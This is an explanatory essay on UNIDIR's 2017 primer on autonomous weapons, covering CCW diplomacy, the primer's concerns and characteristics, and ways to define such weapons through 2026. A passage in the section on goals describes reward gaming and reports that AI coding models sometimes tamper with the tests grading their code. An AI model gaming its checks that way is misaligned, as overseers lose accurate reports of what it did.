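# The UNIDIR 2017 primer on autonomous weapons: concerns, characteristics and definitions

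## The 2017 UN talks and the concerns the primer listed

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is most commonly described as a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Governments disagree about almost everything else, including whether such weapons already exist. Since 2014 they have debated the subject mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty. In November 2017, just before the first formal CCW talks on the subject, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a 34-page primer for the diplomats taking part. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) covers concerns about these weapons, the meaning of technical terms in the debate, and how five governments and the Red Cross had tried to define the weapons.

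### The treaty and its shortened talks

The CCW dates from 1981 and exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself is short, and its rules are in attached protocols, which states negotiate as the need arises. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, list five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers (added in 1996) and explosive remnants of war (2003). By the end of 2017 the treaty had 125 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch (2021) complains. The two later protocols show that the system can produce results, but Davis and Verbruggen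 describe many recent CCW discussions as deadlocked, in part because some parties exploit the consensus rule.

Autonomous weapons reached this forum quickly. Christof Heyns, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, took a report on them to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. By November the CCW's parties had agreed to discuss them, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition seeking a pre-emptive ban, called a rare feat for consensus diplomacy. Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. (UNIDIR dates the meetings from 2013, which is the year of the decision.)

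The German ambassador Michael Biontino, who chaired the third meeting, reported general agreement that no fully autonomous weapon yet existed and that it would be morally unacceptable to let a machine decide over life and death. The first point partly reflected how the delegates had defined their subject. Davis, Boulanin and colleagues observe in *Humanitarian arms control regimes* that some missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) could already select and attack targets once activated. The talks had left these out to concentrate on more futuristic machines.

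In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), although Russia thought this was premature. The GGE's first tasks were to identify the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the term in the UN mandate) and to develop a working definition, a provisional description that lets talks proceed before anyone decides what to regulate. It was also to consider how international law applied, especially international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days in 2017, with one week in April, or in August as a fallback, and another from 13 to 17 November.

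Only the November week of talks took place. Under new UN accounting rules, the money for a meeting had to be in hand 90 days ahead, and several states were behind with their dues. Brazil owed the most, 86 per cent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the UN figures. On 30 May the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, who chaired the CCW that year, announced that there would be no August session. *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (Schmitt, 2017) reported that lack of money had halved the talks. Brazil paid at the end of September. By then Human Rights Watch (2017) was calling 2017 "a lost year thus far".

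### A guide for people with five days

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, funded by governments and foundations, that has done research for disarmament diplomats since 1980. Germany paid for the project behind the primer, though the views in it are UNIDIR's alone. The primer is the sixth paper in a series on the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies. The earlier papers cover how to frame the discussion (2014), "meaningful human control" over weapons (2014), ethics and social values (2015), weapons at sea (2015) and accidents (2016). The sixth surveys the whole debate. It covers concerns, characteristics, three general ways of defining an AWS and six actual definitions, in that order, and ends with a page of conclusions.

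The primer's order follows from its main claim, that which definition a government prefers and which policy it thinks adequate "ultimately depends on what one is concerned about". Two delegates could agree on every technical fact and still write different definitions. One who cannot accept a machine deciding to kill a person would want a definition built around lethal force against people, while one who fears that automated defences will start an unintended war would also include a missile interceptor that never aims at a human being.

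This seems right, even obvious, as advice on how to reason, yet the CCW had spent three years discussing concerns, characteristics and definitions all at once. It is less complete as an account of how governments behave. UNIDIR notes that some participants had already stated their preferred policy. A government that has decided against new rules can pick whichever definition excludes its own weapons, then find a concern to match.

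The ten concerns are human rights and ethics, legality, technology, proliferation and arms-racing, strategic stability, dual use, operations, unintentional risk, autonomy "at rest" or "in motion", and immediacy. Some of these are harms, but dual use is mostly an obstacle to regulation, autonomy at rest is a class of systems, and immediacy is a question of timing. Many are also among the topics that the Review Conference had passed to the GGE. Davis and colleagues summarise those topics as human rights law, responsibility, ethics, stability, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations. The primer adds most on accidents and on software that advises commanders, neither of which is on that list.

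### Ethics, law and what the law leaves out

The international argument began with human rights. In 2013 Heyns called on states to impose national moratoria on certain activities involving what he called lethal autonomous robotics, arguing that machines that choose whom to kill threaten the right to life and human dignity. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. His report also sets out the critics' case that robots could never satisfy the law of war, and that even if they could, nobody should grant them the power to decide who lives and who dies. Better engineering might answer the first objection but cannot answer the second.

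The opposing argument is that autonomous weapons could save lives. Heyns acknowledged that robots do not kill out of revenge, panic or fear, and that they can leave a digital trail for investigators. If such a weapon would kill fewer civilians, rejecting it would mean more civilian deaths, and some people conclude that there is a duty to build it. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE's next session, makes this case at length. It cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy means fewer bombs and smaller warheads, which kill fewer bystanders.

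The bridge story is persuasive evidence for precise guidance, but people chose the bridge, so the story has no bearing on whether a weapon should choose its own targets. The paper's CBU-105 example is closer to that question. The bomb's submunitions use sensors to find and strike tanks and armoured vehicles, though armour is an easy case because civilians seldom drive it.

In the CCW, delegates mostly approached ethics through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention. The clause holds that principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no specific law applies. UNIDIR observes that states gave much less time to ethics in general, and to human rights law outside armed conflict, than to IHL.

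The IHL questions concern a few rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine in advance whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own reviews. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that shares the rule's name, reported that only six states had outlined their procedures in the LAWS discussions. Some states and civil society groups doubted that better national reviews were the best approach.

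UNIDIR concludes that if the question is whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war, the technical and legal barriers become the same. Once engineers prove that the weapon meets the legal standards, there is "no existing legal impediment" to developing, deploying or using it, as long as it continues to meet them.

Read narrowly, the remark is close to a truism, since a weapon that breaks no rule is lawful. But it is unclear what "proven" could mean. Proportionality is judged for each attack, using the information available at the time, so no weapon can be proven to satisfy it once and for all on a test range. A system that keeps learning after its review is even harder to certify. IHL is also only part of existing law. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing in peacetime as well as in war, as Heyns stressed, and it governs police or border guards who use such a weapon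 outside armed conflict. Lawyers also disagree on whether the Martens Clause is a rule in its own right. If it is, a weapon could respect distinction and proportionality and still be unlawful.

Some governments were content with the framing. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the November session, calls the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. Davis and colleagues report, however, that at the Review Conference China had seen considerable uncertainty about whether existing law was adequate and had supported a binding instrument modelled on the blinding-laser protocol.

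More importantly for the primer, asking only whether autonomous weapons comply with the law leaves out many concerns. It excludes the objection from dignity, which applies even to lawful killing. It also excludes the spread of weapons to terrorists, arms races, crises that escalate by themselves, and accidents in peacetime. An autonomous weapon that never harmed a civilian could still contribute to any of these.

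### Weapons that spread and crises that speed up

Two of the concerns arose from uncertainty about the future. The first was the speed of development, about which technologists and governments disagreed so widely that diplomats had no agreed forecast to use in setting policy or deciding what testing and verification to ask for. The second was immediacy, or how soon the problem would arrive. People who picture smarter versions of existing missiles think it is close, while those who picture robot soldiers with general intelligence think it is a long way off.

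UNIDIR expected autonomy to develop incrementally and unevenly, with advances coming largely from private industry. Examples include guidance that works longer without a radio link and power sources that keep an aircraft loitering. No single advance of this kind seems like the one to stop. Heyns still saw a reason to act early, because a technology's risks are hard to know before it exists, and once it exists the interests behind it may be too strong for anyone to control it.

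As autonomous systems become smaller and cheaper and their parts become ordinary commercial goods, individuals and armed groups can get hold of them. Many delegations saw early regulation as the best way to guard against this. UNIDIR agreed only in part, warning that even with rules in place it would remain difficult to restrict the spread fully. Rivalry also spreads autonomy among states, as armed forces that are already modernising add it to keep an advantage and their adversaries do the same. Adversaries also invest in countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons and cyber attacks on the networks that supply autonomous systems with information, which leads to a second arms race.

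The concern about strategic stability is how rivals will act when they field these weapons against each other. UNIDIR quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in artificial intelligence "will become ruler of the world", and reasons that states that believe this will hurry and accept more risk. A state with fewer of its own soldiers in danger may send autonomous weapons on sensitive tasks, such as guarding a border or a strategic site, and may use force sooner. Each side also gains by shortening the time between decision and action. Taken far enough, this leads to a "flash war", in which machines respond to each other's moves faster than any person can step in.

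UNIDIR supports the flash-war argument with reasoning and cites no incident, so the likelihood of such a war is unknown. The United States makes a respectable counterargument that an automatic defence against rockets and mortars can give commanders more time to consider a response, because it stops the first salvo from landing. The flash-war argument is strongest against systems that return fire quickly, rather than those that shoot down incoming shells.

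Dual use makes all of this harder to regulate. States have controlled dual-use goods before, through the chemical and biological weapons conventions and supplier clubs such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. UNIDIR thought such controls were less likely to work here because far more people have the technology, private industry has a large stake in it, and some governments feared that regulation would keep them out of important industries. The experts on the GGE's technology panel that November, however, thought a ban was unlikely to interfere with peaceful AI. UNIDIR also thought verification had received too little attention. It cited as a warning the attempt to add a verification mechanism to the biological weapons convention, which failed because of dual-use materials and the reluctance of key states to restrain their industries or expose company secrets. Inspectors of autonomous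 weapons would face a similar problem, since the same robotic platform can be used to defuse bombs or to carry them.

### Trust, accidents and software that only advises

The operational concerns are those a commander would raise. Commanders may refuse to use a system if nobody is sure it will behave as intended, especially if the law would hold them liable for its unforeseen actions. Swarms make this worse because the group can behave in ways that no single machine does. The need for different forces' systems to work together also adds to the problem. Too little trust wastes a useful weapon, but too much is more dangerous, since soldiers with an autonomous system in their unit may count on protection it cannot give and take risks accordingly. It is hard to correct both errors together because a long run of good performance persuades people to stop checking.

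Giving a supervisor an override button does not guarantee human control either. Heyns pointed out that a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically access, and that people are then effectively out of the loop, even if the system was designed to include them.

Accidents are a separate concern because they can happen without any misjudgement by the user. Complex, hazardous technologies sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee, even with careful planning, training and several layers of backup. UNIDIR devoted its 2016 paper to such failures, and its summary of that paper says that harmful failures can occur outside the situations in which IHL applies and that pairing the machine with a human would not be enough to prevent them. The debate about legal responsibility tends to miss both points.

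Nearly all the CCW's discussion had been about autonomy "in motion", meaning physical systems that act on their surroundings. UNIDIR uses autonomy "at rest" to mean software such as decision aids, which propose sets of targets, calculate whether an attack would be proportionate, or simulate possible courses of action. Such programs are not directly connected to a munition, and a person still makes the decision. But that person relies on the program's output, and someone who over-trusts it enough will simply adopt its recommendation. The opacity of machine learning makes these recommendations hard to check.

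Five months after the primer appeared, the United States presented tools of this kind as a humanitarian gain. It said AI could pick out objects of interest in hours of surveillance video, helping commanders notice civilians they might have missed. American planners already regularly used software to estimate collateral damage, which took minutes instead of the hours or days once needed. Both accounts can be true of the same program, because staff can use quick estimates to examine each attack more thoroughly or, if they are hurried, to approve more attacks.

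AI-assisted targeting is now in use, but the diplomatic talks are still poorly suited to it. A 2020 UNIDIR report placed AI for military decision-making in a "digital grey zone" between AI-enabled weapons and military uses of civilian AI such as logistics. In 2023 UNIDIR examined 18 military tasks that AI could assist, and noted that UN discussion of military AI had so far taken place mainly in the GGE on LAWS. The main effort in 2025 was still about weapons. That September 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the GGE's draft "rolling text", Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports, and 156 states then backed a General Assembly resolution urging the CCW to complete the elements of one. An instrument on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover a program that recommends a target to an officer, who then has a few seconds to approve it.

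### Whether the CCW is the right place

UNIDIR ended its list by warning that the CCW might not be the appropriate forum for all ten concerns, because of its format, membership, expertise, focus or pace. The CCW is a treaty about needless suffering and indiscriminate weapons, so it suits questions of distinction and proportionality better than questions of strategic stability or controls on commercial technology. UNIDIR advised states to go through the concerns one by one, decide which the CCW could handle, and take the rest to other forums, which it did not name, so that the intractable concerns would not hold up the others.

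The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2022) later went further, arguing that the CCW had shown itself incapable of meaningful progress on any part of the subject because it lacked a common purpose and deadlines and worked by consensus. The GGE must also adopt its reports by consensus, under the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that November's meeting of the parties. Time has stayed short as well. The parties planned three days for their annual meeting in November 2025, but it lasted one and dealt mainly with administrative and procedural decisions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

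The argument for staying in the UN talks is that the leading military powers take part in them. Willing states can write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States never joined that treaty and does not accept that its prohibitions bind non-members.

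## The thirteen characteristics and what the primer meant by them

Diplomats at the CCW often used the same word for different things, so UNIDIR went through thirteen characteristics that had come up in the talks and tried to settle what each one meant. Scrutability and mobility are properties of a machine, but accountability concerns people and institutions. UNIDIR concluded that two others, connectivity and speed, are not features of autonomy.

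### Automation and autonomy

UNIDIR considers a landmine automated, not autonomous, although some people call it autonomous because nobody controls when it explodes. An automated system follows "if this, do that" rules in its code or mechanical parts, and its makers set every response in advance. A mine explodes when enough weight presses on its plate, without making any decision.

Phalanx, a gun that has defended ships against missiles for decades, is harder to classify, as is its land-based version, C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Engineers program C-RAM to recognise the signatures of particular rockets and mortars. A person can supervise it, but once it is on, it destroys whatever matches a signature, faster than anyone could react. It still follows "if this, do that" rules, yet the machine is picking out targets and attacking them. In 2018, delegates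 to the CCW talks still disagreed about whether the talks should cover existing weapons like these, according to the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

UNIDIR asked what step beyond C-RAM people feared. It might be aiming at people instead of objects, attacking instead of defending, striking at a time and place that no human approved, predicting an enemy's moves well enough to tempt a government into striking first, or running on AI that nobody understands. A weapon can take one of these steps without the others. For example, a sentry gun that fires at people is defensive and may run on simple software, while a missile that hunts warships is offensive but aims at objects. UNIDIR therefore finds no clear line between automation and autonomy, and narrows the subject by task instead. Few people mind if a weapon navigates by itself. The worry is about its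 critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Among governments that did want a line, France put it at self-learning and Britain at understanding a commander's intent.

People who call landmines autonomous have a point that the "if this, do that" test doesn't account for. In a 2018 guide to AI for the same delegates, UNIDIR distinguished intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action, from autonomy, the freedom a system has in pursuing its goals. A chess grandmaster with tied hands has intelligence without autonomy. A landmine has no intelligence, but it can lie in the ground unsupervised for years, and UNIDIR counts less supervision over longer periods as a sign of greater autonomy.

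### Systems that learn

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules people wrote. In supervised learning, people label the examples, such as pictures of buses and cats, and the program learns which patterns go with which label. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward.

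With any of these methods, developers can train a system on a fixed set of data and then freeze it, or let it keep learning from data it encounters in use. UNIDIR calls this continued change "adaptation" and contrasts it with "adjustment", in which a person switches a system between modes. For example, operators can run the American Patriot air defence system manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically. Switching modes changes how much the machine does, but Patriot does not modify itself.

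The difference matters most for Article 36 reviews. A trained program's behavior depends on a large set of internal numbers that are set during training, and test results are evidence about the particular set tested. If the weapon keeps learning after deployment, the numbers change, and it is no longer the weapon the reviewers approved. Freezing the numbers solves this problem, but the weapon then cannot learn from surroundings that its developers failed to anticipate.

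Diplomats later tried to address this in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Because both provisions cover only "significant" changes, a weapon could make a thousand small updates, none of them significant, and end up far from the version that passed its review.

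### Goals, black boxes and indifference

Many learning systems work by maximising a number that may not capture what people want. UNIDIR's example is a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt. It can score highest by dumping the same dirt and collecting it again, indefinitely. UNIDIR adds that the robot might break its own sensors so that it no longer perceives dirt. That would earn nothing under the first reward, and would work only if the designers rewarded the robot when the floor looked clean to it. So a designer who changed the reward to stop the dumping could end up with a robot that breaks its sensors instead.

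Later experience has supported this part of the primer. By 2026, reward gaming was a familiar problem in AI models that write software. These models sometimes tamper with the tests that grade their code instead of fixing the code.

Someone also has to decide what the number should measure for a weapon. It could be targets destroyed, lives saved, collateral damage avoided or explosives conserved, and these goals conflict. UNIDIR warns against resolving the conflict by averaging them. In an invented example, one attack scores 10 for military value, 10 for speed and 1 for sparing civilians, while another scores 6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, although it is nearly the worst possible attack for civilians. A minimum score for civilian protection would rule it out, but a person would have to choose that minimum.

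UNIDIR also expected optimisation in complex surroundings to take a lot of computing time. Its guide from the following year gives a reason to doubt that this would limit weapons much. UNIDIR reported that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 more to train its network, but only four to play. Most of the computing can therefore be done before a weapon leaves the factory. This also matters for proliferation, because groups that could never train such a system may be able to run one.

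On scrutability, or explainability, UNIDIR said the connections in a deep neural network (one with many layers of simple processing units) are so complex that it is almost impossible to understand how the system reached its output. Work on "explainable AI" was then in its infancy. UNIDIR's claim is now somewhat too strong, because researchers can trace some of the steps inside large networks, and many models write out their reasoning in words. But the written reasoning can omit what produced the answer, and no method fully explains a large network's decisions. An investigator trying to learn why a weapon mistook a school bus for a troop carrier would probably still get only a partial explanation.

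UNIDIR calls machines "agnostic", meaning that a system will attempt its task regardless of where, when or by whom it is used, even in the wrong place. Engineers can make it report a confidence level, but people choose the level at which it may fire, and the system applies that threshold whether it is 90 or 99 per cent.

UNIDIR's reason, that autonomous systems do not understand concepts, is harder to defend today. In 2018 UNIDIR could still describe all existing AI as narrow, limited to one task or field. A single general-purpose model can now write software, describe a photograph and prove theorems. Developers also train such models to refuse some requests, so a machine's behaviour can depend on what people use it for. Whether any of this amounts to understanding is disputed. The practical warning still applies either way, because refusals depend on choices that people made in training,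 and the models still give wrong answers with confidence. A missile that carries only a small, frozen image classifier still works the same way whatever people use it for.

The primer uses a related term, distributional shift, inconsistently. The term normally means a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, as when a classifier trained on vehicles in a desert has to work in a snowy town. UNIDIR uses it that way when discussing agnostic machines. Under mobility, however, it describes a frozen system encountering unfamiliar data without calling this distributional shift. It gives that name instead to the problem of whether a system that keeps learning can tell when it does not know something, which is a question about detecting the shift. More varied training data reduces the first problem, while the second calls for a system that lowers its confidence,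 or stops, when it detects unfamiliar surroundings.

### Predictable, reliable, precise, accurate

Delegates often said that automated weapons, unlike autonomous ones, are predictable. For UNIDIR, predictability means knowing with high probability how a system will act at a particular time, and reliability means performing consistently well, as expected. A gun that jams on every third shot is perfectly predictable, but it works only 67 per cent of the time. A system can also be very reliable in trials but unpredictable elsewhere, which is more worrying. If a drone identifies its targets correctly in 1,000 out of 1,000 desert trials, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate under those conditions at probably below 0.3 per cent. But the trials are weak evidence of how it would behave in a city, so nobody could predict that with the same confidence.

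Predictability also depends on whether people are trying to predict a weapon's mechanism or its effect, and the effect matters more for the law. A landmine's mechanism is about as predictable as a weapon's can be, but the person who buries it doesn't know who will step on it.

These terms were still disputed nine years later. A July 2026 draft of the GGE's final report required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep that provision, arguing in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. In the last week of talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations objected to wording, apparently these four terms, that was not agreed language in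 IHL and had no shared interpretation, according to a transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

He tried to save the wording by adding an explanation of what it meant. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text omits all four terms. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. UNIDIR's call for conceptual clarity now seems well judged, although a government that dislikes a requirement can always claim that its terms are unclear.

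Precision and accuracy are easier to separate. Suppose a gun fires four shells that land within 1 metre of one another but 20 metres east of the aim point. The gun is precise but inaccurate, and the crew can correct it by adjusting the sights. A second gun's shells land 20 metres north, south, east and west of the aim point, and adjusting the sights won't help. A statistician might call this gun accurate but imprecise, because the average position of its shells is the aim point. UNIDIR measures accuracy by the distance between aim point and impact, which makes the two guns about equally inaccurate.

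The primer also uses accuracy to mean the correct identification of targets. Suppose a sensor correctly classifies 95 per cent of both military and civilian vehicles, and 20 of the 1,000 vehicles that pass it are military. It would flag 19 of the military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones, so 72 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A missile that struck within a metre of each flagged vehicle would be extremely precise but would hit civilians most of the time.

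UNIDIR concludes that the issue is how much of the decision about what to attack is left to the weapon, not how precisely the weapon strikes. A satellite-guided bomb goes to coordinates that a person chose and hits whatever is there. Other munitions fly to an area and search for a type of target, such as a tank, a ship or a radar. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile goes further, because the missiles in a salvo can coordinate which of them will attack which vessel.

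The GGE ended up close to this view. In den Bosch told delegates that its 2026 characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. If people specify only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it, the system is covered. He distinguished this from a specific group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the characterization would cover missiles that search for any warship in an area, but might not cover the same missiles if an officer chose a fleet and they only divided its ships among themselves.

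### Lethality

The word "lethal" in LAWS excludes weapons meant to injure or subdue people without killing them, and weapons aimed at objects. UNIDIR doubts that either exclusion is safe. It would be fairly easy to give a less-than-lethal weapon lethal force, and weapons that attack buildings or radars can also kill people nearby. Users or adversaries could also modify such weapons to attack other kinds of target.

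Weapons that aim at people raise different concerns depending on how well they can identify their targets. The Super aEgis 2, a sentry gun, uses infrared sensors to lock on to a human-sized shape up to two kilometres away. A shape does not show whether someone is a soldier or a farmer, so a weapon this crude may fail the test of distinction. A more advanced weapon that recognised faces or behaviour might pass, but using it could look more like assassination than war.

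In 2018 some delegations considered lethality essential because it was in the mandate of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. Others replied that legal duties arise from any use of force, whether or not anyone dies. By December 2025 the second view had largely prevailed, since the group's draft does not exclude a weapon merely because it can be used to damage objects or to injure people without killing them.

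The distinction between people and objects remains contested. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It warns that a civilian bus, for example, could carry troops for a time and then return to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. The July draft contained neither rule.

### Accountability

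UNIDIR's boldest argument is that autonomous weapons make accountability impossible in practice. In an army, soldiers answer to commanders, who answer to their own superiors and finally to the state. An autonomous weapon makes many of the choices about how to carry out a commander's order, which weakens the causal link between the order and the result, and nobody can punish the weapon for those choices. Someone is still accountable on paper, but if every unforeseen act counts as an accident, the operator, the commander and the state may all escape blame.

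This goes too far. UNIDIR's own concern that commanders will refuse to use these weapons for fear of liability depends on the opposite being true. Commanders may well be unsure whether they will be held liable, but the primer cannot treat both outcomes as settled. Calling something an accident also doesn't excuse everyone. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town is reckless even without foreseeing the particular deaths, and after the first malfunction, a second is foreseeable. States can also be responsible for what their armed forces do, even if no one proves that an individual intended it. The gap is in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended.

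In 2018, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts stated that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group applied this principle to a weapon's whole life cycle, from political direction through research, testing, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. Some delegations added that spreading human control over several stages does not dilute responsibility.

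The principle that someone must answer for a weapon's actions rules out blaming the machine. It does not refute UNIDIR's claim about what would happen in practice, because it does not identify the responsible person or supply the evidence. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

The December 2025 draft was more practical. It included investigation and reporting of incidents, training, and controls that operators can understand. The group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and in den Bosch later told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that it also has measures on responsibility and accountability. But Human Rights Watch complains that the final version removes references to design and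 development. In those stages, engineers make many of the choices whose results later look like accidents.

### Systems of systems

Blame is even harder to assign when no single machine made the attack. In a system of systems, each part can work alone, but together they behave in ways nobody could predict from the individual parts. UNIDIR saw a loophole here. One drone might only search, another might only relay data, and a launcher might only fire at coordinates it receives. None of them both selects and attacks targets, so none is an autonomous weapon, but the combination is. A government could therefore buy and review each part separately without ever reviewing the combined weapon.

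The CCW Group of Governmental Experts partly closed this loophole in its December 2025 draft, which described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components, so the parts need not share a body. The word "integrated" clearly covers a swarm that one company designed to fight as a unit, but it is less clear whether it covers a surveillance drone and a gun from different makers that soldiers connect in the field with a few lines of code. Reviewers could miss that combination even under the new wording, because it would not exist until after they had approved the parts.

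### Connectivity, speed and mobility

UNIDIR describes the lack of a communications link as a reason for wanting autonomy, though delegates often listed it as a characteristic of autonomy. Radio links are poor or absent under water and in space, enemies jam them, and a stealthy craft may need to avoid transmitting. But engineers can still give an autonomous weapon a link and decide when and how often it connects.

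This is right as a matter of definition, but whether a weapon has a communication link matters a great deal, because without one nobody can call off an attack. In 2018 delegations argued for maintaining communication, even if intermittent, between the weapon and the chain of command. The 2025 draft offered self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation as alternatives for a weapon out of contact.

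Speed is also a motive for autonomy, because missile and cyber defences have to react faster than people can. UNIDIR writes of systems that act in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. That is an exaggeration, since a single clock cycle of a 4-gigahertz processor takes 250 picoseconds, but even a system that acts in milliseconds is too fast for people to keep up with.

To reduce the risk of accidental escalation, UNIDIR suggests a system that understands the situation better and so might hold its fire, giving both sides a way out. This could mean pairing the machine with a human or using more complex AI. Each option has a drawback that the primer does not weigh. Adding a human loses some of the speed that justified the system, and more complex AI is likely to be harder to scrutinise.

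Mobility, unlike the other two, is a real property of some autonomous systems, but UNIDIR assigns it only to autonomy in motion. Mobility is a problem only because conditions may change between deployment and impact, leaving the weapon in a situation that its training did not cover.

This can also happen to a weapon that does not move. A column of refugees can walk into a sentry gun's field of fire, and targeting software on a server can receive data from a war very different from the one it was trained on. Limiting a weapon to a defined perimeter, as the 2025 draft proposed, keeps it in the place its operators chose, but they still have to notice when that place changes.

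## Three ways to define an autonomous weapon, and the order proposed for them

A delegate who understood all thirteen characteristics would still have to decide which belong in a definition. By October 2017, nineteen states wanted a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, but there was no agreement on what it would cover. UNIDIR sorted the existing definitions into three approaches, which describe the machine, the person using it, or the tasks that person hands over to it.

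### Describing the machine

The technology-centred approach defines an AWS as a physical object with particular technical features. Arms negotiators are used to working this way. For example, the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 requires every anti-personnel mine to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. An inspector can test for that without knowing anything about the army that laid the mine. This is an advantage over definitions based on people or tasks, which are harder to check, though UNIDIR gives the technology-centred approach little credit.

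UNIDIR objects that such negotiations end up "splitting the category" into good and bad weapons. The governments that own the weapons devise the technical criteria, and negotiators can lose sight of the harm the weapons do as they bargain over those criteria. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty contains a compromise of this kind. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The drafters were worried about scattered and unexploded bomblets, so they treated the ability to find a target as one reason to exempt a weapon.

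This method works poorly for autonomy because engineers can add autonomy to any weapon, or to any part of one. A vehicle may navigate by itself but wait for a person before firing, and a single gun may have manual, automatic and autonomous modes. A definition based on the technology of 2017 would also have dated quickly and needed regular review. UNIDIR worried that the reviews might not happen if a treaty lacked the money to hold its meetings, leaving new weapons outside the definition.

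Governments could also comply with the wording of a technical definition while defeating its purpose. They might agree, for example, to restrict only offensive systems and exempt defensive ones, such as Iron Dome missile defences or armed sentry robots in a marked no man's land. UNIDIR objects that offensive and defensive systems are physically identical, so an owner could convert one into the other just by changing the conditions under which it may fire. A laser that shoots down drones can be turned on other targets. The objection holds for lasers and sentry guns, but not for every system. The interceptor of THAAD, another missile defence on UNIDIR's list, would make a poor offensive weapon because it carries no explosive warhead and destroys missiles by colliding with them.

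UNIDIR's best example is a self-driving supply convoy. An army would want it to fight off thieves, so engineers would fit it with sensors and a gun. A technical definition of a weapon system might leave the convoy out because its main purpose is to carry food or equipment, even though it would have what it needed to find and shoot people.

The last objection is that many governments do not feel they understand the technology well enough to take part in a technical discussion, which leaves the drafting to the governments that build the weapons.

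### Describing the person

The human-centred approach describes what people still do. Delegates speak of a person "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before attacking, "on the loop" if it attacks unless the person steps in, and "out of the loop" if the person can do neither. The best-known idea of this kind is meaningful human control, the principle that people must keep real control over the use of force. The non-profit Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013, and many states have endorsed it without agreeing on what it requires. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment".

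Diplomats can discuss all of this without knowing engineering. UNIDIR adds that the approach starts from what governments already want, some control over their weapons, and that it fits IHL, which holds people responsible and assumes they use judgement. It also makes room for ethics, which discussions limited to technology or law tend to leave out.

The phrase probably spread partly because "meaningful" is vague. Acheson (2017) writes in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that every state in that November's talks believed some human control was necessary. The Netherlands thought it was enough for people to control the "wider loop" by choosing the kinds of target, the weapon, and the time and place before launch. Brazil replied that this helps establish who is responsible, but that a weapon's compliance with IHL depends on control in the "inner loop", at the point of attack. Both governments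 could endorse human control and still disagree about whether a missile that nobody can recall is acceptable.

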